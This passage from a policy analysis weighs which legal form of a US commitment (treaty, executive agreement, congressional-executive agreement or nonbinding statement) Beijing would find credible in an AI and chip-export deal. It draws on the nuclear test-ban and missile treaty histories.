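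China's spending is better evidence of real distrust than its statements, because it costs more. Beijing has supported Huawei and other domestic chipmakers for years, and Zheng says that China would be reluctant to use American chips in its most sensitive work even if Washington offered them. But China would want its own chip industry even if it trusted the United States, so this evidence does not show how much it distrusts American promises.

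### Which route would matter to Beijing?

No Chinese official or scholar appears to have publicly compared the four American routes. The white paper suggests that Beijing can accept different legal forms. In 2024 China asked the other nuclear powers to promise, in a treaty or a political statement, not to use nuclear weapons first. It wants legally binding agreements on biological weapons and weapons in space, and either a treaty or an executive agreement would meet that demand.

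China's conduct on the treaty banning all nuclear tests is a possible sign that it cares about Senate consent. China and the United States both signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it and China has not ratified it either. Many foreign experts think China is waiting for the United States to ratify first. If so, China cares about the Senate's vote when its own concession depends on that vote, though it could also be using the Senate as an excuse to avoid committing itself.

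For clauses 1 and 2, a nonbinding commitment would probably be enough, since Beijing has already accepted the incident channel in that form. An executive agreement based on a statute could improve on the vague "consensus" about chips by giving China a text to quote, but it would not stop a president from withdrawing and changing the license rules again.

The two missile treaties give Beijing good reason to doubt that a treaty on AI would last. A congressional-executive agreement with its own domestic law would be more likely to change China's calculations. Congress could fix the terms for chip licenses in the law, so that a department could not unilaterally tighten them three days before a summit. The dispute over Taiwan also gives Beijing reason to take US laws seriously.

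This is a weak inference from a few cases, and the members of Congress who would have to pass such a law mostly want tighter chip controls. The evidence would be much stronger if Chinese negotiators asked for approval by Congress, as Iran asked for a guarantee that would outlast Biden's presidency.
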